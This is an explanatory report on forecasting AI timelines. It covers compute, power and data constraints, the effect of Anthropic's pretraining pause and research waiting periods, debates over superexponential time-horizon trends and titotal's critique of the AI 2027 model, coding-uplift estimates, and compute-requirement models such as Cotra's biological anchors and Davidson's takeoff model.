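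OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's working AI compute, probably 15–20% at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined share of 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Sometime around 2028 to 2031, then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little room to gain more share, and their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate.

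The table shows how much such a slowdown would delay forecast milestones if compute was growing fourfold a year beforehand and progress is proportional to compute growth. The columns give the delay for milestones that, on the old trend, would arrive one year and three years after the slowdown begins.

| New growth in compute a year | Milestone one year later | Milestone three years later |
|---|---|---|
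| 3-fold | 3 months | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1.3-fold | 4.3 years | 13 years |

If compute growth fell to the industry's current growth rate, the delay would be months or perhaps a year and a half. A delay of a decade would require compute growth to slow to nearly the rate at which chips become more cost-effective, about 1.3-fold a year.

### Which limit comes first

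Chips and memory are the most immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

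Part of the shortage comes from running AI rather than training it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year. For a model of fixed size, the number of tokens that existing and new chips could supply is growing only 3.4-fold a year. When a model writes, the usual constraint is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI expects computing power to become the tighter constraint in the long run. These estimates are very uncertain because nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models behind current demand.

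Serving customers can therefore slow research even while a company's total compute grows quickly. If total compute quadruples in a year but the share left for research falls from 60% to 40%, research compute grows only 2.7-fold. But revenue from customers also pays for more chips.

Newer chips are particularly good at running AI agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A company might therefore find it easier to expand its AI workforce than its training runs and experiments. How easily labour and compute can substitute for each other would then matter more.

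Delays in electricity supply and construction can keep companies from using chips they have already bought. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in October 2025 that the company might have chips in stock with no powered building to put them in. AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So far, though, power has delayed individual projects more than it has slowed overall growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast more than ten in 2027.

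Money will probably become the tighter limit once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making them more dependent on borrowing or other outside funds.

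Without a growing share to draw on, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. For that to happen, GATE's wider loop, in which automation pays for more chips, would have to operate within a few years.

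Progress wouldn't stop at once if investment stopped growing. Suppose chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and companies then freeze spending at the past year's level, while chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year and none wear out. The total stock still grows by 78%, 57% and 47% over the next three years, to about four times its original size. If progress is proportional to compute growth, those three years yield about as much progress as 1.5 years at the old pace, so forecasts slip by about 1.5 years.

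These limits probably matter little for forecasts of AC or SAR in 2027 or 2028, because the leading AI companies can still outbid others for scarce chips. Forecasts that put the same milestones in the 2030s are much more sensitive to these limits.

### When training data run short

Larger training runs also need more data. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling rule, developers should increase model size and training text roughly in proportion, so four times as much compute calls for about twice as much text. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations for models to copy, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI better than they are.

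The Llama 3.1 family is a small example of compute growing while data don't. Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions on the same text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker suspected that this was why the largest models fell below the line. When they recalculated how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same training loss (its error in predicting text) with an ideal balance of model size and text, the fit improved from 91% to 95%. In their equation, a shortage of text would appear as a falling γ, but they didn't estimate how large that effect would be in future training runs.

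There is little sign of such a slowdown yet. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows training loss improving much faster over the past year or so. This is only one company's data, though, and the projected shortage of text is still two years away.

Developers also now rely less on internet text. In mathematics and coding, models attempt problems and learn from whether their proofs are valid or their programs pass tests. This can provide new training data as long as developers can find suitable problems, although it takes compute. AI research suits the method fairly well, because an agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. A shortage of human text therefore seems more likely to delay AC or SAR by limiting the gains from large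 training runs than by depriving AI of examples of research.

Feedback is slower in other fields, such as biology, where Chan and colleagues note that advances may depend on real-world trials that are slow, noisy or expensive. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI needs five rounds of feedback to match the best specialists in some branch of medicine, and that each round takes a year because patients have to respond to treatment. The AI then needs five years, however fast it thinks, unless it can learn from fewer rounds or from existing records. A few fields like this could cause the delay between SAR and TED-AI that people with long timelines often expect.

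Few timeline models represent limits on data. METR's equations have no term for data, and neither do Tadepalli's or those of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Davidson and Houlden count better data among the possible gains from software but don't model a shortage. The AI Futures Project's forecasters account for data by personally adjusting their model's results. Models without a data term still reflect past data growth, because it contributed to the trends they extend. But their sensitivity analyses can't measure how much a shortage would matter, because they have no data parameter to vary.

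### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which gave forecasters a concrete case to model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the work to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced it in a sequel to a September essay in which he had called for slower AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails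 in new essay*.

The AI Futures Project's model implies a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the pause's length. The group thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use a better method than one that started in November. Larsen and colleagues describe the same effect in their analysis of a proposed limit on pretraining, where unused improvements accumulate and a company that later resumes training can catch up quickly. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to reach SAR through post-training, the later stages that teach a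 model to carry out tasks. If so, reaching SAR doesn't depend on the next pretraining run.

The equation from the compute-slowdown forecast gives a larger figure. Suppose, pessimistically, that the pause delays every future training run by six weeks but doesn't affect experiments. Larger training runs account for 1/(1 + r) of progress, or about half, so milestones slip by about three weeks. If Anthropic catches up after this one run, the equation gives no lasting delay.

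A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it slows the feedback loop itself. Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for the industry, would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

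Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because research always relies on slightly older AI, but it stays in the range of weeks or months because that AI is only a little worse. All these estimates come from versions of one takeoff model, in which software feedback drives most of the late progress. If large training runs matter more than that model assumes, delaying them would delay superintelligence by more than these estimates.

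## Whether capability trends curve upward

A compute slowdown would make the time horizon grow more slowly, but the AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less progress than the one before, which would speed growth up. If so, the trend curves upward even on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line. In the group's original model, this assumption alone can move the forecast date for AC by two decades.

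### What the growth factor does

The formula in the first section counted the doublings between the present horizon and the one AC needs, and gave each the same length. The AI Futures Model adds a doubling difficulty growth factor, d, which is the effort needed for one doubling divided by the effort needed for the doubling before. (The letter stood for the doubling time in that earlier formula.) If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

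waiting time = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or simply n × T when d is 1. The table gives the wait in months when T is five months.

| d | 5 doublings | 15 doublings | 25 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 54 | 72 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 75 | 125 | never |
| 1.1 | 31 | 159 | 492 | never |

Five doublings would take the horizon from 2 hours to 64 hours, and d hardly matters for a target that close. Fifteen doublings would take it to about 32 working years, and the dates forecast with d = 0.9 and d = 1.1 are then ten years apart. With 25 doublings, they are 37 years apart.

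The value of d also determines how much the target affects the forecast date. Moving the target from 15 doublings away to 25 makes it about a thousand times longer. This adds less than seven months to the time needed to reach it at d = 0.9, just over four years at d = 1, and almost 28 years at d = 1.1.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that the AI Futures Model applies d to effective compute rather than to months. Suppose the first doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is growing by one order of magnitude a year. Fifteen doublings then take 3.2, 6 or 12.7 years at d = 0.9, 1 or 1.1, close to the figures in the table. If growth drops to half that pace after three years, they take 3.4, 9 or 22 years. The slowdown adds two months at d = 0.9 but three years at d = 1, because much more of the required growth in effective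 compute remains when it begins. AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster, so the time horizon can curve upward over time even at d = 1.

### How far it moves the date of AC

The AI Futures Model's median for d is 0.92. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, found that changing d could move AC from 2028 to 2049, with the later date for d = 1, a plain exponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings, d = 1 gives 2034 or 2035, and a user who set d to 1 in the public version of the model got 2042. The dates for d = 1 differ by up to 15 years because they also depend on the horizon needed for AC and the current doubling time.

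In another test, posted on a forum, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 put AC in January 2040. Keeping d at 0.9 and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months put it in December 2039. In both cases superintelligence followed about 4.2 years after AC, compared with 2.7 years under the original settings. The tester concluded that a higher d probably slows the takeoff mainly by making it start later, when computing power and staff are growing more slowly. A higher d can therefore delay superintelligence by more than it delays AC.

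### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project's previous model drew the most detailed public criticism of an upward curve. The group published it in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The version that extrapolated time horizons gave 45% weight to an upward curve with d = 0.9, 10% to a downward curve, and the rest to an exponential.

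In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal argued that the upward curve had neither a good theoretical justification nor support from data. If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after T / (1 − d). With the model's median doubling time of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, this took 45 months before any speed-up from AI research. The formula doesn't include the present horizon or the target, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date however weak today's AI is. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

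*Response to titotal's critique* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. The forecasters tie the ease of a doubling to how capable the AI is, so a weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Suppose each doubling takes 90% as long as the last (d = 0.9), the first takes five months, and the target is 15 doublings away. Cutting the present horizon to a sixteenth adds four doublings. If the first doubling still takes five months, AI reaches the target only three and a half months later. If the whole curve shifts, as the forecasters recommend, the delay is 26 months.

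That is a sensible way to treat a much weaker AI, but it doesn't deal with measurement error. If METR had overstated every AI's horizon sixteenfold, the doubling time would still be correct, so there would be no reason to lengthen it. The forecast would slip by only three and a half months, compared with 20 months under a plain exponential. Titotal also objected that the model included no uncertainty about the present horizon. The forecasters replied that adding some would have had little effect, which is true only because the curve is so insensitive to the present horizon.

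Running the model backward exposed a mistake, because it implied that AI research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. The code set AI's speed-up of research at 1.1 in the present and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and filled in the values between them by steady percentage growth. Extended into the past, this rule gave speed-ups below 1. Lifland had meant to apply it to the speed-up minus 1, which would have kept the speed-up above 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

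Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later. With the other corrections, including some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters called such revisions normal in a young field and argued that a flawed model was still better than intuition alone.

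They agreed with titotal that past data can't determine the shape of the curve. Titotal had fitted two upward curves, each with three parameters, to METR's measurements, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

### Reasons to expect an upward curve

The forecasters therefore rely mostly on theory. An AI that outperforms people on coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers made a similar argument when they introduced the time horizon.

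An AI's time horizon could be infinite because it measures tasks by how long they take people. The AI would only have to complete whatever people could complete, however long they needed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI would be a finite system, with a horizon of perhaps 10,000 years but never infinity, which would be right if the horizon measured how hard a task is in itself. The AI's success rate might still drop below the required 80% on extremely long tasks, which the forecasters consider unlikely but not negligible.

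Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't establish when the steepening starts. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached a century and only then grow faster, which would be too late to make AC arrive much sooner.

Another argument is that longer tasks depend on different skills. An AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but to go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks it would need to get better at planning, dividing up work and noticing its own mistakes. Lifland expects these skills to improve together, because so many long tasks draw on them, and therefore expects later doublings to take less effective compute. But titotal points out that AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

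Lifland thinks the steepening will become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what the estimates implied for d. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. The model uses a single value for the whole curve, and 0.7 would fit the past poorly. A median of 0.92 may therefore understate the steepening at the longest horizons, if Lifland's intuitions about projects lasting years apply to AI.

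The measurements show faster growth since 2023. Tadepalli's 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time are 162 to 223 days for 2019–2025 and 107 to 161 days since 2023, so they narrowly fail to overlap. In METR's January 2026 update, the trend for the whole period also fits a straight line slightly less well than before. But a trend can switch from one exponential to a faster one without continuing to accelerate. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which lets models learn from the results of their own attempts. It predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so fast. The AI Futures forecasters themselves regard the speed-up as weak evidence for an upward curve.

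More data could help distinguish between these explanations. At d = 0.92, the doubling time falls by a third every five doublings. If effective compute kept growing at a steady rate, the doubling time would fall from the recent 131 days to about 86 days after a year and a half. If the trend had instead made a one-off jump to a faster exponential, the doubling time would stay at 131 days.

### Reasons to doubt it

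The same measurements can support a curve that flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had set records on METR's tasks by November 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's. The fitted S-curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

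The comparison of errors is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the raw horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Squared errors in the raw horizons depend mostly on the few newest models. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at its steepest point. Ge and colleagues' curve is steepest in mid-2025, so if it were right, horizons would never go much beyond double their mid-2025 level. METR's data up to Claude Mythos, in May 2026, still show exponential growth.

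Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning abilities that developers began training into models in 2024. The first curve was steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. A series of such curves can look exponential for years if a new method takes over each time gains from the previous one slow. Growth continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods. The model can't predict whether they will, and Ge and colleagues present it as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

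A more basic problem is that equal jumps in time horizon may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time people needed to do it. Difficulty rose steadily with that time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

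A constant d can't describe a pattern like this. If difficulty flattened again between a week and a year, the horizon would grow quickly through that range and appear to accelerate. d would be above 1 for a while if difficulty rose more steeply there. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will hold for longer ones. Lifland expects the curve to steepen in a range that is almost entirely beyond these measurements.

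Growth may also stop accelerating before the horizon becomes infinite. If the research loop has a minimum generation time, as Ord expects, growth speeds up only until it becomes a fast exponential. A formula with a constant d could fit the accelerating period well and still give the wrong date for a distant target.

None of this shows that d is 1 or more. But no one can yet measure d at the horizons where it matters, so any choice between 0.9 and 1 is mostly a judgement, and it can move the forecast for AC from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

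### Replacing time horizons with coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its main method. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, and also uses company revenue. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to AC, and that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon trend will curve upward.

With Kokotajlo's inputs from the first section (2x uplift now, 20x at AC, and five months for uplift minus 1 to double), the simple version gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

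| Change | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | June 2029 |
| AC needs 32x | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x now | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x now | September 2027 |

Each change alone moves the date by about a year or less. Combining 1.2x with the eight-month doubling time gives the start of 2031, and combining 4x with the 3.5-month doubling time gives May 2027. These dates are more than three and a half years apart, a far smaller range than the two decades that d alone can produce in the horizon-based model.

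The range is smaller mainly because AC is only 4.2 doublings away. Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 18 if each doubling of uplift minus 1 took 0.9 times as long as the last, and 25 if each took 1.1 times as long. The same values of d made a difference of ten years over 15 doublings. The full AI Futures Model does make uplift accelerate as AI approaches AC, because in that model AI takes over the last coding tasks completely instead of always leaving a few to people.

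Uplift avoids much of the dispute over d, but its 20x target may not mark the point at which AI can do without programmers. Kokotajlo got 20x by lowering the full model's median of 32x, which follows from how that model combines human and AI labour. If a few coding tasks prove very hard to automate, uplift could reach either figure while programmers are still needed. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggests that the trend could slow if AI's reliability and judgement improve more slowly than its technical ability.

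### How little is known about present uplift

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4x on average. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone is probably higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement based on all three.

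People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Inexperience with AI explains part of that error, so the experiment is weaker evidence about Anthropic's staff in 2026.

The surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey followed an unusually large jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasters correct for this by treating the model as if it had arrived on Anthropic's long-term trend, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

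Employees may well exaggerate, but exaggerating by a constant factor would distort the forecast only to a limited extent. If the true gain had always been half the reported one, uplift would have risen from 1.125x to 2.5x. The gain's doubling time would be the same, and AC would be one doubling further away than a forecast starting from 4x implies. A growing exaggeration would distort the forecast more, because it would also make the doubling time look too short.

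Kwa tried to estimate uplift from behaviour instead, in a mid-2026 analysis whose assumptions others at METR dispute. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time coding. How much faster they now code depends on how that share has changed. Kwa calculated the new share for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. At σ = 0.5, they would now spend 17% of their time coding, so to merge eight times as much code they must code 23 times as fast. At σ = 3, they would spend 95% of their time coding and need to be 4.2 times as fast.

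Taken literally, 23x would mean that Anthropic had already passed Kokotajlo's threshold for AC, but AI completed only 26% of the company's research and development with high-level supervision in August. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people ask it for programs they would never have written themselves. In METR's earlier experiment, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for these extra lines would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.

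The effect on researchers' total output is much less sensitive to σ. Before any correction, Kwa calculates that total output rises 2.75x when coding is 23 times as fast and 3.07x when it is 4.2 times as fast, because people gain more time for other work in the first case. After allowing for differences in the value of code, Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x. Kwa therefore recommends measuring code output rather than coding speed, which is a problem for a forecast anchored to coding speed.

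Some of the disagreement is about how to define uplift. The AI Futures Model has treated having four times as many engineers as equivalent to having the same engineers work twice as fast, so a 4x uplift in headcount is a 2x uplift in speed. A forecaster who put the wrong one into the simple formula would get the date of AC wrong by eight months. Answers to surveys about how much more people get done may mix the two.

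### Comparing the three anchors

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift or time horizons. The AI Futures forecasters found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the current pace is about tenfold a year. They expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If, for illustration, AC required revenue to rise a hundredfold, it would be two years away at tenfold annual growth and almost three at fivefold. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AC.

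Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift because they come from controlled tests, but they need the longest extrapolation. Uplift has the clearest connection to AC, but its present value is the least reliable. The group gives uplift the most weight. This seems right because better surveys and experiments could settle its present value within months, whereas settling d at horizons of months or years would require tasks that take people that long.

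For Kokotajlo, all three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the group took as an encouraging sign. The agreement is limited evidence because the same person chose the inputs for each anchor. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

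Changing the method also had little effect on the forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AC had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, when the model still relied on time horizons. In August his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all including personal adjustments to the model's output. The forecasters differ much more about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it arrives by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

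## Models built on compute requirements

Before forecasters had time horizons or uplift surveys to extrapolate, they estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need and when computers could supply it. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the brain's processing speed. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions hold up surprisingly well, but Moravec's 30-year revision shows how much the date depends on the inputs.

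### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, developed this idea into a full forecast in a report on "biological anchors", with a median date for transformative AI of about 2050. Cotra started from the number of computing operations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. In the model, that number falls by a steady percentage each year as algorithms improve, and the largest training runs grow because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. The forecast date is when the largest training run reaches the required number of operations.

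The human brain gives a rough scale for the compute requirement. A standard estimate is that it performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a 30-year-old has used about 10^24 operations to learn everything they know. By 2023 developers had completed a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, and the resulting model wasn't transformative, so models trained with present methods evidently learn less per operation than people do.

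Several of Cotra's anchors are based on a brain-sized network that learns from examples, as today's models do. The compute needed to train it depends on how long it must run on each example before it can learn from it. An example that takes a month requires about 260,000 times as much compute as one that takes ten seconds. Cotra's highest anchor is the amount of computation evolution performed in producing the human brain.

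Davidson (2023) reports in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that Cotra's method gives a date of 2043 for a requirement of about 10^33 operations, 2050 for 10^36 and 2062 for 10^39. The first thousandfold increase adds seven years and the second adds twelve. At the average rate over this range, the choice between ten-second and month-long examples changes the date by about 17 years.

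The second increase takes longer because Cotra assumed that training budgets would grow by only 3% a year once they reached about $200 billion. From then on, most growth comes from algorithms and hardware, each of which doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years:

yearly growth in effective compute = 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 1.03 ≈ 1.8

At 1.8-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes 12 years.

The assumption about algorithms was deliberately cautious, since most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years. A rough interpolation between the three dates above, with the requirement for 2050 held fixed, shows that a doubling time of two years brings the date forward to 2048, one year brings it forward to about 2041, and five years pushes it back to about 2059. The effect is large because any error in the doubling time builds up every year from 2020.

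Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the requirement from language models instead of the brain, as the compute needed to make a model's writing hard to tell from a person's. It has no feedback loop, so the growth rates that users enter multiply. Suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year, hardware becomes 35% more cost-effective and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes three years. If algorithms only double in efficiency each year, the same increase takes 3.6 years. Raising the requirement tenfold adds a year in the first case and 1.2 years in the second.

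### Adding AI's own contribution

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model takes its compute requirement from Cotra but lets AI speed up progress before the requirement is met. Its milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks in the world economy, a much broader milestone than AC or SAR. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year. Davidson also forecasts how long the transition will take, starting when AI could readily automate 20% of those tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020.

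In the central scenario, 20% automation takes 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms and full automation takes 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders plausible, because the evidence is indirect and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20% to full automation, a gap of about five orders. Extrapolating from studies of brain size and IQ, which Davidson admits is heroic, gives only about two. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from short examples but needed month-long examples for the rest, the gap would exceed five. One reviewer thought the gap was probably the most important input to the work and that some of this evidence rested on conceptual mistakes.

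Davidson's model applies the software models' law of motion to both software and hardware. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of hardware efficiency. In the model, spending starts to grow faster when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because investors then "wake up" to its potential.

The gain from partial automation depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67. At that value, automating a share f of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−f), and by 1/(1−f)^3 if AI labour is unlimited. Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% raises it by a factor of 4 to 64. The same rule applies to research.

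A simpler version of the model shows when this feedback starts to matter. The longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out Davidson's reasoning in full, uses the formula

growth in research input = (1−f) × growth in human input + f × growth in effective compute

If effective compute grows at 100% a year and human input to software research at 25%, AI's contribution overtakes the planned growth in human input when f reaches 25%. Allowing for bottlenecks raises this threshold to perhaps 35%. Below the threshold, progress depends mainly on how fast people increase their spending, much as in Cotra's forecast.

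Davidson built up the forecast for the transition in stages, which shows how much each part of the model contributes. A simple calculation that counts only human investment gives eight years. The full simulation, which has more bottlenecks, gives 12 years if AI does none of the work and five if it helps with research and production. In the Monte Carlo simulation, the median is about three years. The simulation replaces draws that combine a low requirement with a wide gap, because they imply that AI could already do much more than it can. This reduces the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the transition to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens it by another year.

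### What moves the date and what moves the transition

Epoch AI wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. The table compares the two batches of 10,000 draws mentioned in the first section. The batch on the left uses a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, and the batch on the right uses a much lower distribution.

| | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
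|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Transition, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Transition, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Transition, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by about ten years and shortens the median transition by 14 months. The two changes are proportionally similar, since the wait from 2023 roughly halves and the transition shortens by about 40%. In calendar time, though, the requirement affects the date far more than the transition, especially at the late end of the forecast, where the 80th percentile moves by 26 years.

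*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the model, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, probably for slightly different inputs. These differences are small compared with the effect of the compute requirement.

The requirement affects the transition partly because the gap can't exceed the distance between today's training runs and full automation. A low requirement also means the transition begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by giving one run a larger share, which is faster than building more chips. Counting only human investment, Davidson estimates that a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two to three years to cross and a gap of four orders takes about eight years.

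A wider gap brings full automation sooner but lengthens the period between 20% and 100% automation, if the requirement for full automation stays the same. Suppose that requirement is 10^36 operations. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations. With a gap of six, it can do them at 10^30, so it starts to help with research much earlier. A forecaster who narrows the gap because a sudden takeoff seems likely must therefore also accept a later date for full automation, unless the requirement changes too.

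The next table lists these effects alongside Davidson's estimates for other changes. The rows start from different versions of the model, so their effects can't be added up.

| Change | Date of full automation | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement falls from 10^36 to 10^31 | about 10 years earlier | 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| Gap narrows from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude | later | 5 to about 4 years |
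| AI helps with research and production | about 6 years earlier | 12 to 5 years |
| Algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed | 2 to 5 years earlier | shorter |

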